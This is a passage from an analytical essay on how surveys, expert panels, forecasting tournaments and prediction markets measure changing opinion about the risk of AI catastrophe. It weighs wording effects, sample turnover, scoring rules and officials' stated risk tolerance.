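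In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes and got a median of 2% for the worst. Adding this result to ESPAI's would make the sequence 5%, 2%, 5%, 5%. But most of their respondents read a different definition, under which machines had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a weaker system than ESPAI's HLMI, so anyone who thinks risk grows with capability should give it a lower number. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in overall optimism between people who read the two definitions, however, so the change of wording may not be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, surveys of similar people differed by three points, so a change of that size is weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

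The conditional question also covers a single, very high level of capability. A researcher whose danger line rose from GPT-4 to automated AI research could have given the same answer about HLMI throughout, since both levels are below HLMI. Respondents may also have taken "in the long run" to include HLMI's more powerful successors. Expectations about those successors have changed little. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI was 10% in all three rounds. The median chance for within 30 years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the later rounds.

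### Tasks, occupations and other changes of wording

ESPAI's results show how much wording can affect forecasts. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later.

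Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so wide. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who get the automation question first consider four jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and try to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make full automation seem harder.

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation grew from roughly 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022, so the measured change in opinion depends on which question an analyst follows. The HLMI date moved one year closer, while the full automation date moved 26 years further away. An analyst with only the automation question would have reported that researchers had grown much more sceptical about AI, and one with only the HLMI question would have reported no change. Some of this difference is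 probably noise, because the automation figures rest on just 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

The shift after 2022 is more robust. Both dates moved closer, by 13 and 48 years. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as those who gave years for fixed probabilities, but still closer than the 37 years implied by both groups together in 2022. The direction of the change is therefore fairly secure, though its size depends on how the question is asked.

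Wording affects the risk questions too. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 5% when the question asked about a catastrophe resulting from advances in AI, and 10% when it asked about one resulting from a failure to control AI. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any catastrophe that results from a failure to control AI also results from advances in AI. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. If AI Impacts had asked the general question one year and the loss-of-control question the next, the median would have doubled without anyone changing their mind.

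Answers to the conditional and general questions are inconsistent in a similar way. If only HLMI or something beyond it could cause a catastrophe, assuming that HLMI arrives should raise the probability or leave it unchanged. In 2023 the mean was 9% with that assumption and 16.2% without it. Some respondents may expect weaker systems to cause the catastrophe, or may regard permanent disempowerment as less than "extremely bad". The format probably matters too, because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes may be reluctant to give the other four low probabilities.

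### Asking the same people again

A repeated cross-section can show that a group's answers have changed, but not whether its members changed their minds or new members brought different views. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so much of the sample had probably entered it after the 2016 survey.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by writing to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 responded, and 49 gave usable forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones. These 49 saw the same definition of HLMI and the same question format as in 2016. In 2016 their combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062, and in 2019 it was a 50% chance by 2076.

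That looks like a marked lengthening, about as large as the shortening that ESPAI recorded in 2023. But the 2023 forecast draws on 1,714 people, while this change comes from a group of 49, in which a handful of changed answers can move the result by years. Zhang and colleagues ran randomisation tests, which check how often a difference as large would arise if the year of each answer were assigned by chance. These and some additional tests indicated that the change was not significant at the 5% level. Among their new respondents, the date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample under the same method of analysis, and this difference was not significant either. However, the new respondents had the easier definition, so the similar dates may hide a slight lengthening.

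The newly contacted researchers expected 13 of 18 specific milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, they predicted an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller in 2034 instead of 2059. Their forecasts were earlier even though the 2019 questions set a stricter standard, which required someone to have publicly achieved the milestone, not just to be able to. Two groups of researchers can evidently differ by decades on specific tasks while giving almost the same date for HLMI.

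These results don't show whether individuals came to see HLMI as more or less dangerous. Zhang and colleagues asked their panel about long-run impact, but they pooled the panel's answers with those of new respondents and compared only the combined results with 2016. Panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP can follow the same people's estimates of risk over time.

### Objections and replies

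In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond, so those who did may have been unusually concerned about AI. Grace replies that most recipients could not have known the survey covered extinction, and that about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She calls the response rate typical or better for a survey of that size. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from a University College London team, reached more than 4,000 researchers, but Grace puts its response rate at 4%.

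Only 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given it little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so committed worriers can't be the source of that number.

Grace's conclusion that it would take massive bias to produce the 5% median is too strong for the conditional question. Because 58% of respondents answered 5% or above, the true median would be below 5% if researchers who would have answered less than 5% were about a quarter less likely to respond than the rest. Differences of similar size exist between other groups. When Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, industry workers were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Neither fact shows that opinions about risk affected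 who took part, and one known imbalance would tend to lower the survey's median. People who took their first degree in Asia responded less often than average, and they gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, 10% against 5% for those educated in Europe or North America.

For measuring drift, a bias that stays the same from round to round matters much less than one that changes. The bias in these surveys could well change, because each round has attracted publicity and the invitations link to earlier results, so later recipients are more likely to know what to expect. Grace and colleagues partly addressed this concern in 2023 by adding four venues whose authors were less likely to have seen the survey before. Those authors gave much the same answers as authors from NeurIPS and ICML.

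Other critics object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. AI Impacts has no direct reply to the charge of leading questions, but the survey's design makes it unlikely that one loaded phrase produced the result. Before the survey went out, test respondents explained aloud how they understood the questions. Several wordings of the extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%, and half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. However, every version mentions extinction, and any mention of it may raise the estimates. If so, the estimates are too high in every round, but the trend may still be accurate.

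Some also suspect that the survey serves its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

People who aren't used to tiny probabilities may write a round number such as 5% when they mean something like one in a million. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, examples of rare events lowered the public's estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace doubts that this explains ESPAI's results, because a person who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or far more, and it is hard to believe that someone who wrote 50% meant a tiny risk. Those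 who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates than the rest. Her argument is persuasive about the level of the median, but rounding could still hide a trend, because a researcher whose real estimate fell from 7% to 4% might well write 5% both times.

Grace concedes that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. That is a smaller problem for a study of the danger line, because the line depends on what people believe, whether or not they are right. A bigger problem, which she also concedes, is that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment or some other disaster. If respondents' idea of an "extremely bad" outcome changed between rounds, the same 5% could refer to different outcomes.

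### What ESPAI leaves out

No ESPAI question measures risk tolerance. A researcher who gives HLMI a 5% chance of ending in extinction may consider that risk intolerable or worth taking to cure most diseases.

The closest evidence of a trend in tolerance comes from a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The share of respondents who wanted it to have higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median estimate of conditional risk did not change, so researchers may have become less willing to accept the same danger. But they may equally have decided that safety research had become more useful or was falling behind the rest of the field, and they could believe either without their tolerance having changed.

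In 2023 AI Impacts also asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 39% a faster one. Someone who prefers a slower pace may still want to reach HLMI eventually, so the answers don't show whether respondents would refuse to go beyond some level of capability. The question was new that year, so only the unpublished 2024 round could provide a second measurement.

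## Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction platforms

ESPAI draws a new sample for each round, so it can't show whether any particular researcher has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can, because it has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025. The institute also ran a tournament in 2022, which provides earlier estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. Users of prediction platforms can revise their estimates on any day.

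### Who sits on LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three LEAP surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who earned that title through unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. LEAP's organisers looked for the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, whereas ESPAI's respondents are all authors at AI venues.

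Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and panellists explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts. The institute plans to run LEAP for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions from the second year on.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps only if most of them stay in the panel. In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warned that economists who tracked the average forecast of a panel with changing membership were confusing turnover with changes of mind, and recommended tracking sub-panels whose members stayed the same.

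A change in a panel's membership can be mistaken for a change in opinion, and on AI risk the error could be large because opinions are so far apart. For one study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If a panel of 100 people had 52 members with the first view and 48 with the second, its median would be 20%. If five of the concerned members then left, the median would drop to 0.12%, although nobody had changed their mind. The institute chose its 22 people for their disagreement, so an ordinary panel would have more members in between and its median would move less.

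The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. About 28% of the people who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to AI risk, compared with 14% of those the institute invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave the under-represented groups more weight and found that their main results hardly changed. But the first three waves were about AI's progress and use, and the groups may disagree more about catastrophe than about those topics.

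### What changed in nine months

Panellists in wave 1 (summer 2025) and wave 8 (April and May 2026) forecast how great AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They divided 100% among the levels of the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The mean expected level rose by 0.20 among experts, from 7.86 to 8.06, and by 0.39 among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89. Among the public it rose by only 0.07. In both waves, experts most often considered electricity's level the likeliest, but the share who did so grew from 38% to 53%.

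About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These large changes mostly cancelled out, so a repeated cross-section would have detected only the small rise in the average. Some of them are probably noise, because few people can remember how they divided 100% among ten levels nine months earlier. The institute could measure the noise by asking the same question twice within a few weeks, before opinions have had much time to change.

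This scale measures impact, not danger. A person could choose level 10 because they expect AI to end most disease or because they expect it to end humanity. Superforecasters raised their estimates of impact the most, yet in the same wave about 70% of them expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The answers also depend on timelines, since a person who comes to expect powerful AI in 2035 rather than 2045 will predict a greater impact by 2040. The comparison shows that panellists came to take AI more seriously, but it isn't evidence of where they would draw the danger line.

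### Two points on the risk curve

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, came much closer to the danger line. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and once on the assumption that it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

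| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two scenarios describe different levels of capability, so the answers are two points on the curve *R*(*c*), the conditional risk at each level. An expert who agreed with both medians and had a risk tolerance of 5% would place her danger line above the assistant in the slow scenario and at or below the AI that rivals the best humans. She would object to both scenarios if her tolerance were 1% and accept both if it were 15%.

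Repeating the question would therefore test directly for drift. Suppose the same experts answer in 2027 and their median for the rapid scenario has fallen from 10% to 6%, while their median for the slow one is still 2%. An expert with a tolerance of 8% whose answers matched these medians would accept a system she would have refused a year earlier. Analysts would know that her belief about the risk had changed, because a probability of catastrophe doesn't depend on how much risk a person will tolerate. Because the question fixes the pace of progress, a change in timelines should not affect the answer much.

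The two points are only rough, however, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 while the forecasts run to 2100. In the slow scenario, AI could still surpass humans in 2050, so part of the 2% must come from systems much stronger than an assistant. The forecasts for 2030 avoid this problem, and they differ more between the scenarios, by more than twelve times instead of five. Their weakness is that in the rapid scenario the strongest systems may arrive only shortly before the deadline and have little time to do harm.

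The scenarios also differ in speed. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress was dangerous because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Part of the gap between 2% and 10% therefore comes from the risk of reaching a capability quickly, and someone might accept the same capability if it arrived in 2060. The formula for the danger line includes only capability, so it doesn't account for speed.

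The question will also become less useful as 2030 approaches. In 2026 panellists don't know whether progress up to 2030 will be slow or rapid, but by 2029 they will know roughly which one happened. If AI has already passed the slow scenario by then, they will have to imagine a world they know to be false. A repeat in 2027 would therefore be far more informative than one in 2029.

No repeat has appeared so far. Wave 10, which ran in June and July 2026 and appears to be the latest with published results, covered AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects Americans to live to 95 on average by 2100 if progress is rapid, and to 85 if it is slow. Experts also expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 in the rapid scenario and 1.65 million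 in the slow one.

These forecasts are relevant to risk tolerance because people may accept more danger for a larger reward. But LEAP has no question about how much danger its panellists would accept for ten more years of life. If a second round showed that they expected greater benefits and the same risk, they would have a reason to raise their danger lines, but an analyst wouldn't know whether they had.

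### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

In Wave 1, LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. When LEAP published its first results in November 2025, it reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. Many readers also took the question for an estimate of how likely rapid progress was.

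In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why the share of panellists someone expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability they give to rapid progress. One panellist might think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and that everyone will recognise it if it comes. Another might think that the panel will split evenly whatever happens. Both should predict that 50% of panellists will choose "rapid", although the second may consider rapid progress nearly impossible.

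Disagreement among the future panellists also tends to push low probabilities up. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her best forecast of the share is

0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.29

so a report that treated her answer as a probability would overstate her belief by nearly half.

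It is unclear how many panellists made this calculation. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. Some answers are probably forecasts of votes and others plain probabilities, which is why Titotal considers the result permanently uncertain.

The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a plain probability would be impossible to score, whereas votes can be counted. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rests on several results. Titotal accepts both points but would have asked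 for the plain probability as well.

An unnoticed change in wording between rounds can be mistaken for drift. If a later wave asked directly for the probability of rapid progress and the answer was 35%, an analyst who trusted the original report would see a rise of 12 points, some or all of which could come from the new question. Wave 8's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a milder form of the same problem. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, and the median date if it happens was 2050. The 80% is a real probability, but it combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

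### The 2022 tournament

Four years before wave 9, the institute had asked another group about the same kind of catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made their own forecasts first, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

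| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Extinction here includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other, and paid participants who did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

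The format may partly explain why participants barely affected each other's estimates. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wished he could have called people to discuss their assumptions. According to another comment, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Still, participants had strong incentives to argue, so their small effect on each other suggests that large shifts would more likely come from events than from debate.

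Together, XPT and LEAP appear to show a fall in estimated risk. Both define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. In 2022 the median AI expert in XPT gave this a 12% chance by 2100. In 2026 the median LEAP expert gave it a 2% chance with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who held both views would give an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, below the 2022 figure.

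But the two expert groups are very different. About 42% of XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, while LEAP's organisers weighted their first survey so that people with ties to the movement made up only 12%. LEAP also counts economists and policy specialists as experts, whereas XPT's figure comes from AI specialists. These differences could easily explain a gap of a few points, and would have lowered the 2026 estimate even if every individual had become more worried.

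A survey after the tournament also shows how much XPT's estimates depended on timelines. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arose by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. Among the experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, and the later one did not specify the cause. Even so, a typical superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would have raised her estimate of extinction risk more than fourfold without considering AGI any more dangerous.

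### What the scores show

Superforecasters had reason to bring their timelines forward. By 2025 the answers to 38 of XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with results on four AI tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across the four tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

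LEAP's panellists have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In wave 8, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. While that survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

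People who keep underestimating AI progress will have to keep shortening their timelines. Their overall risk estimates should then rise even if their danger lines don't move.

XPT's scores don't show which group's estimates of catastrophe deserve more weight when the two disagree. The experts were more accurate on AI but not on the other subjects, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. People's accuracy was also not correlated with their estimates of long-term risk.

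The organisers also measured skill by reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers to questions about the distant future. People who did this well gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. However, superforecasters earned their higher scores mainly by predicting one another, which is weak evidence that they can predict catastrophes. Hadshar suggests that they may have predicted one another well because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

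### Prediction platforms

LEAP and XPT select their forecasters, whereas prediction platforms accept almost anyone. On Metaculus, users enter a probability, which they can update later, and the site takes a median of their latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. On Manifold, users trade shares with play money. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens, so a price of 0.69 implies a probability of 69%. Kalshi and Polymarket run similar markets with real money. Unlike on Metaculus, participants in these markets have more influence if they stake more money, so one rich and confident trader can move a price that many cautious traders had agreed on.

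Hadshar compares two Metaculus forecasts with XPT's results. Metaculus users gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure will kill more than 10% of people by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that AI will cause extinction by then. Each figure lies between the medians of XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts. The second Metaculus figure is nearly half of the first, which would mean that about half of such catastrophes kill everyone. The ratio is about a fifth for XPT's superforecasters and a quarter for its AI experts. Metaculus users may expect AI catastrophes to be deadlier than XPT's participants do, or different people may have answered the two Metaculus questions.

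Changes in who takes part also make a platform's history hard to interpret. A frightening news story may attract new users who were already worried, raising the forecast even though no earlier user has revised theirs. Engelberg and colleagues' remedy would be to follow only those who forecast in both periods. But platform users choose when to return, and those whose views haven't changed have little reason to log in, so the returning group will include too many people who have changed their minds. Treating everyone else as unchanged would also be wrong, since many of them have just lost interest. LEAP largely avoids this problem because it asks everyone at the same time and pays them to answer even if their opinion hasn't changed.

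### Why a bet on extinction cannot pay its winner

Scores and prices encourage honest forecasts only if the forecaster is alive to benefit. Suppose that a person believes extinction has probability *p* and reports probability *q*. Under one common scoring rule she loses *q*² points if humanity survives and (1 − *q*)² points if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

(1 − *p*)*q*² + *p*(1 − *q*)²

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she should report what she believes. But nobody will score her forecast after an extinction, so the second term disappears. Her expected loss is then (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* is zero. She will therefore get the best score by reporting no risk, however worried she is.

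Real-money prediction markets have the same defect. A share that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, who would be dead when it paid. A trader who would otherwise hold the share until then should therefore sell it at any price above zero. If everyone reasoned this way, the price would fall towards zero even if traders thought extinction was likely.

Long delays can stop the price from falling that far. At a price of 3%, a trader could pay 97 cents to bet against extinction by 2100 and collect $1 when the century ends, a profit of three cents over about 74 years. The same 97 cents at 4% interest would grow to more than $17. Few people will tie up their money for that long to correct a price they consider too high. Some may buy extinction shares in the hope of selling them for more after alarming news, but then the price reflects what traders expect other traders to believe.

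Two people can get around the problem by reversing the order of payment. The doubter gives the worrier $100 today, and the worrier pays back a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity survives. If that sum is $200, then, ignoring interest, the worrier gains on average only if she puts the chance of extinction by that date above 50%. The method works poorly for smaller risks. At a risk of 3%, the fair repayment is about $103, so ordinary interest or a slight doubt about whether the worrier will pay would affect the terms more than her opinion of AI.

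The XPT used reciprocal scoring because the organisers could compare forecasts with other people's forecasts straight away. However, this method rewards people for knowing the common opinion, so someone with good private reasons to disagree has no financial incentive to reveal them.

These difficulties are most serious for extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave most forecasters alive, although paying out their winnings might be difficult. LEAP's definition is therefore better suited to scoring than a question about extinction, but most people who make forecasts for 2100 still won't live to see them scored.

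Forecasters can also bet on what experts will say. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a market on whether the next ESPAI survey will produce a median above 5% on the conditional question about high-level machine intelligence. An undated copy of the page shows a price of 69%. The market can pay its winners because AI Impacts will publish a number whether or not AI is dangerous. But someone who thinks AI is harmless could buy "yes" if they expect researchers to become more worried. And because the median has stayed at exactly 5% in every published round, "no" could win even if many researchers had grown more worried.

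### Questions that resolve sooner

Some of LEAP's questions concern events that could happen within a few years. In wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035.

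An event of this size would fall well short of the catastrophe that defines the danger line, but it would be a good test of how people learn. The institute already has panellists' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and could ask the same people again after such an event. Some panellists expect warning events to lead to protective laws before anything worse happens. If a disaster did lead to such laws, they could reasonably lower their estimates, while others raised theirs because AI had turned out to be more dangerous than they thought.

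Wave 9 also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. This forecast covers both where governments will draw their own line and whether they will have the power and will to enforce it.

On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that the order did not resolve the question, because Anthropic had already released both models and the question covered only restrictions on a first release. A government can therefore act against a model without resolving the forecast, so anyone who uses the eventual resolution date as evidence of when officials became alarmed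 will have to check for earlier government actions.

Panellists also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos from the public. Those who expected an early restriction took it as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable, so governments would soon have to step in. Those who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves. If the median date moves from 2030 to 2033 in a later wave, panellists may think that officials have become more tolerant of risk, that the models are safer, or that companies are holding back more of them. Panellists' written reasons might help distinguish these explanations, which the date alone can't do.

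## Surveys of officials and national security specialists

LEAP's panellists can predict when governments will restrict an AI model, but officials will make that decision, and they may draw the danger line somewhere else. In the two-state model of a race to superintelligence, a mutual pause depended on each government's beliefs about losing control, whether or not they were correct. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for surveying policymakers, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive their situation rather than from the situation itself.

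AI researchers' views are a poor guide to those of officials and national security specialists. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security specialists to weigh speed against safety, 32% leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed and 38% wanted a balance. The questions differed, so wording may explain part of the gap. The specialists may be more worried than the researchers about biological weapons. Of those who answered an optional section on the subject, 70% said AI already raises the risk or will within three years. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns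 Hopkins Center for Health Security, who hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models.

### A survey that asked about tolerance

The specialists' answers come from the AI Risk Barometer, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists policymakers' appetite for risk among the things IST wanted to measure. The project's model was the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead at those odds. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement, funded the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped design and analyse it.

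The think tank sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed the survey and received $150 each. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47% had experience in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President.

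The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers on loss of control ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly presents the 33% median as the share of respondents who expected loss of control.

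Respondents gave much lower estimates for catastrophe, which the survey defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. About 40% put the chance at 5% or more, including 26% who put it at 10% or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

The survey then asked about tolerance: how high a chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for the "economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership". That phrase comes from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who paraphrase the question and do not print the questionnaire. The answers were:

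| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% (by subtraction) | about 15% |
| 5% to under 20% | about 14% |
| 20% or more | 12% |
| Too uncertain to name a limit | 24% |

Only 56 people gave concrete answers about both the risk and the limit. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 22 (39%) put it in a lower one, and 9 (16%) chose the same range for both. The think tank's headline figure, that 61% judged the risk to be at or above their own limit, combines the 25 with the 9. But someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both might have meant a risk of 2%, below a limit of 4%. According to one chart heading in the report, most experts place the risk above their threshold, but only 45% put it in a higher range.

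If all of the other 55 respondents considered the risk acceptable, the share of the whole sample who put the risk at or above their limit would be 31%, and if none did, it would be 80%. At most 27 of the 55 said they were too uncertain to name a limit, so at least 28 must have given no usable estimate of the risk or skipped a question.

### How close this comes to the danger line

Respondents gave both an estimate of risk and a tolerance, which are most of what the formula for the danger line requires, but the survey didn't tie the risk to a level of capability. The estimate for 2050 is a headline risk, which averages a respondent's conditional risks over all the levels that AI might reach by then, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so if her headline risk is above her tolerance, she must consider at least one of those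 levels too dangerous. In that case, her line is somewhere within what she thinks AI could reach by 2050, but the survey can't show whether it is at next year's models or at superintelligence.

A respondent whose headline risk is below her limit may still refuse superintelligence. Suppose she sees a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2050, a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and no danger from anything weaker. Her headline risk is 3%. If she tolerates up to 5%, she counts among the 39% who are below their limit, but she would refuse superintelligence because its 30% risk exceeds her tolerance.

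A person whose estimate of the risk exceeds her limit may not want the United States to hold back. The survey asked about any catastrophe that AI causes, including one that begins abroad, and 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. She might put the risk at 10% if the United States pursues leadership and at 12% if it stops. Both figures exceed a limit of 5%, but she would still prefer to go ahead. This may be one reason why only a third of respondents leaned towards safety over speed.

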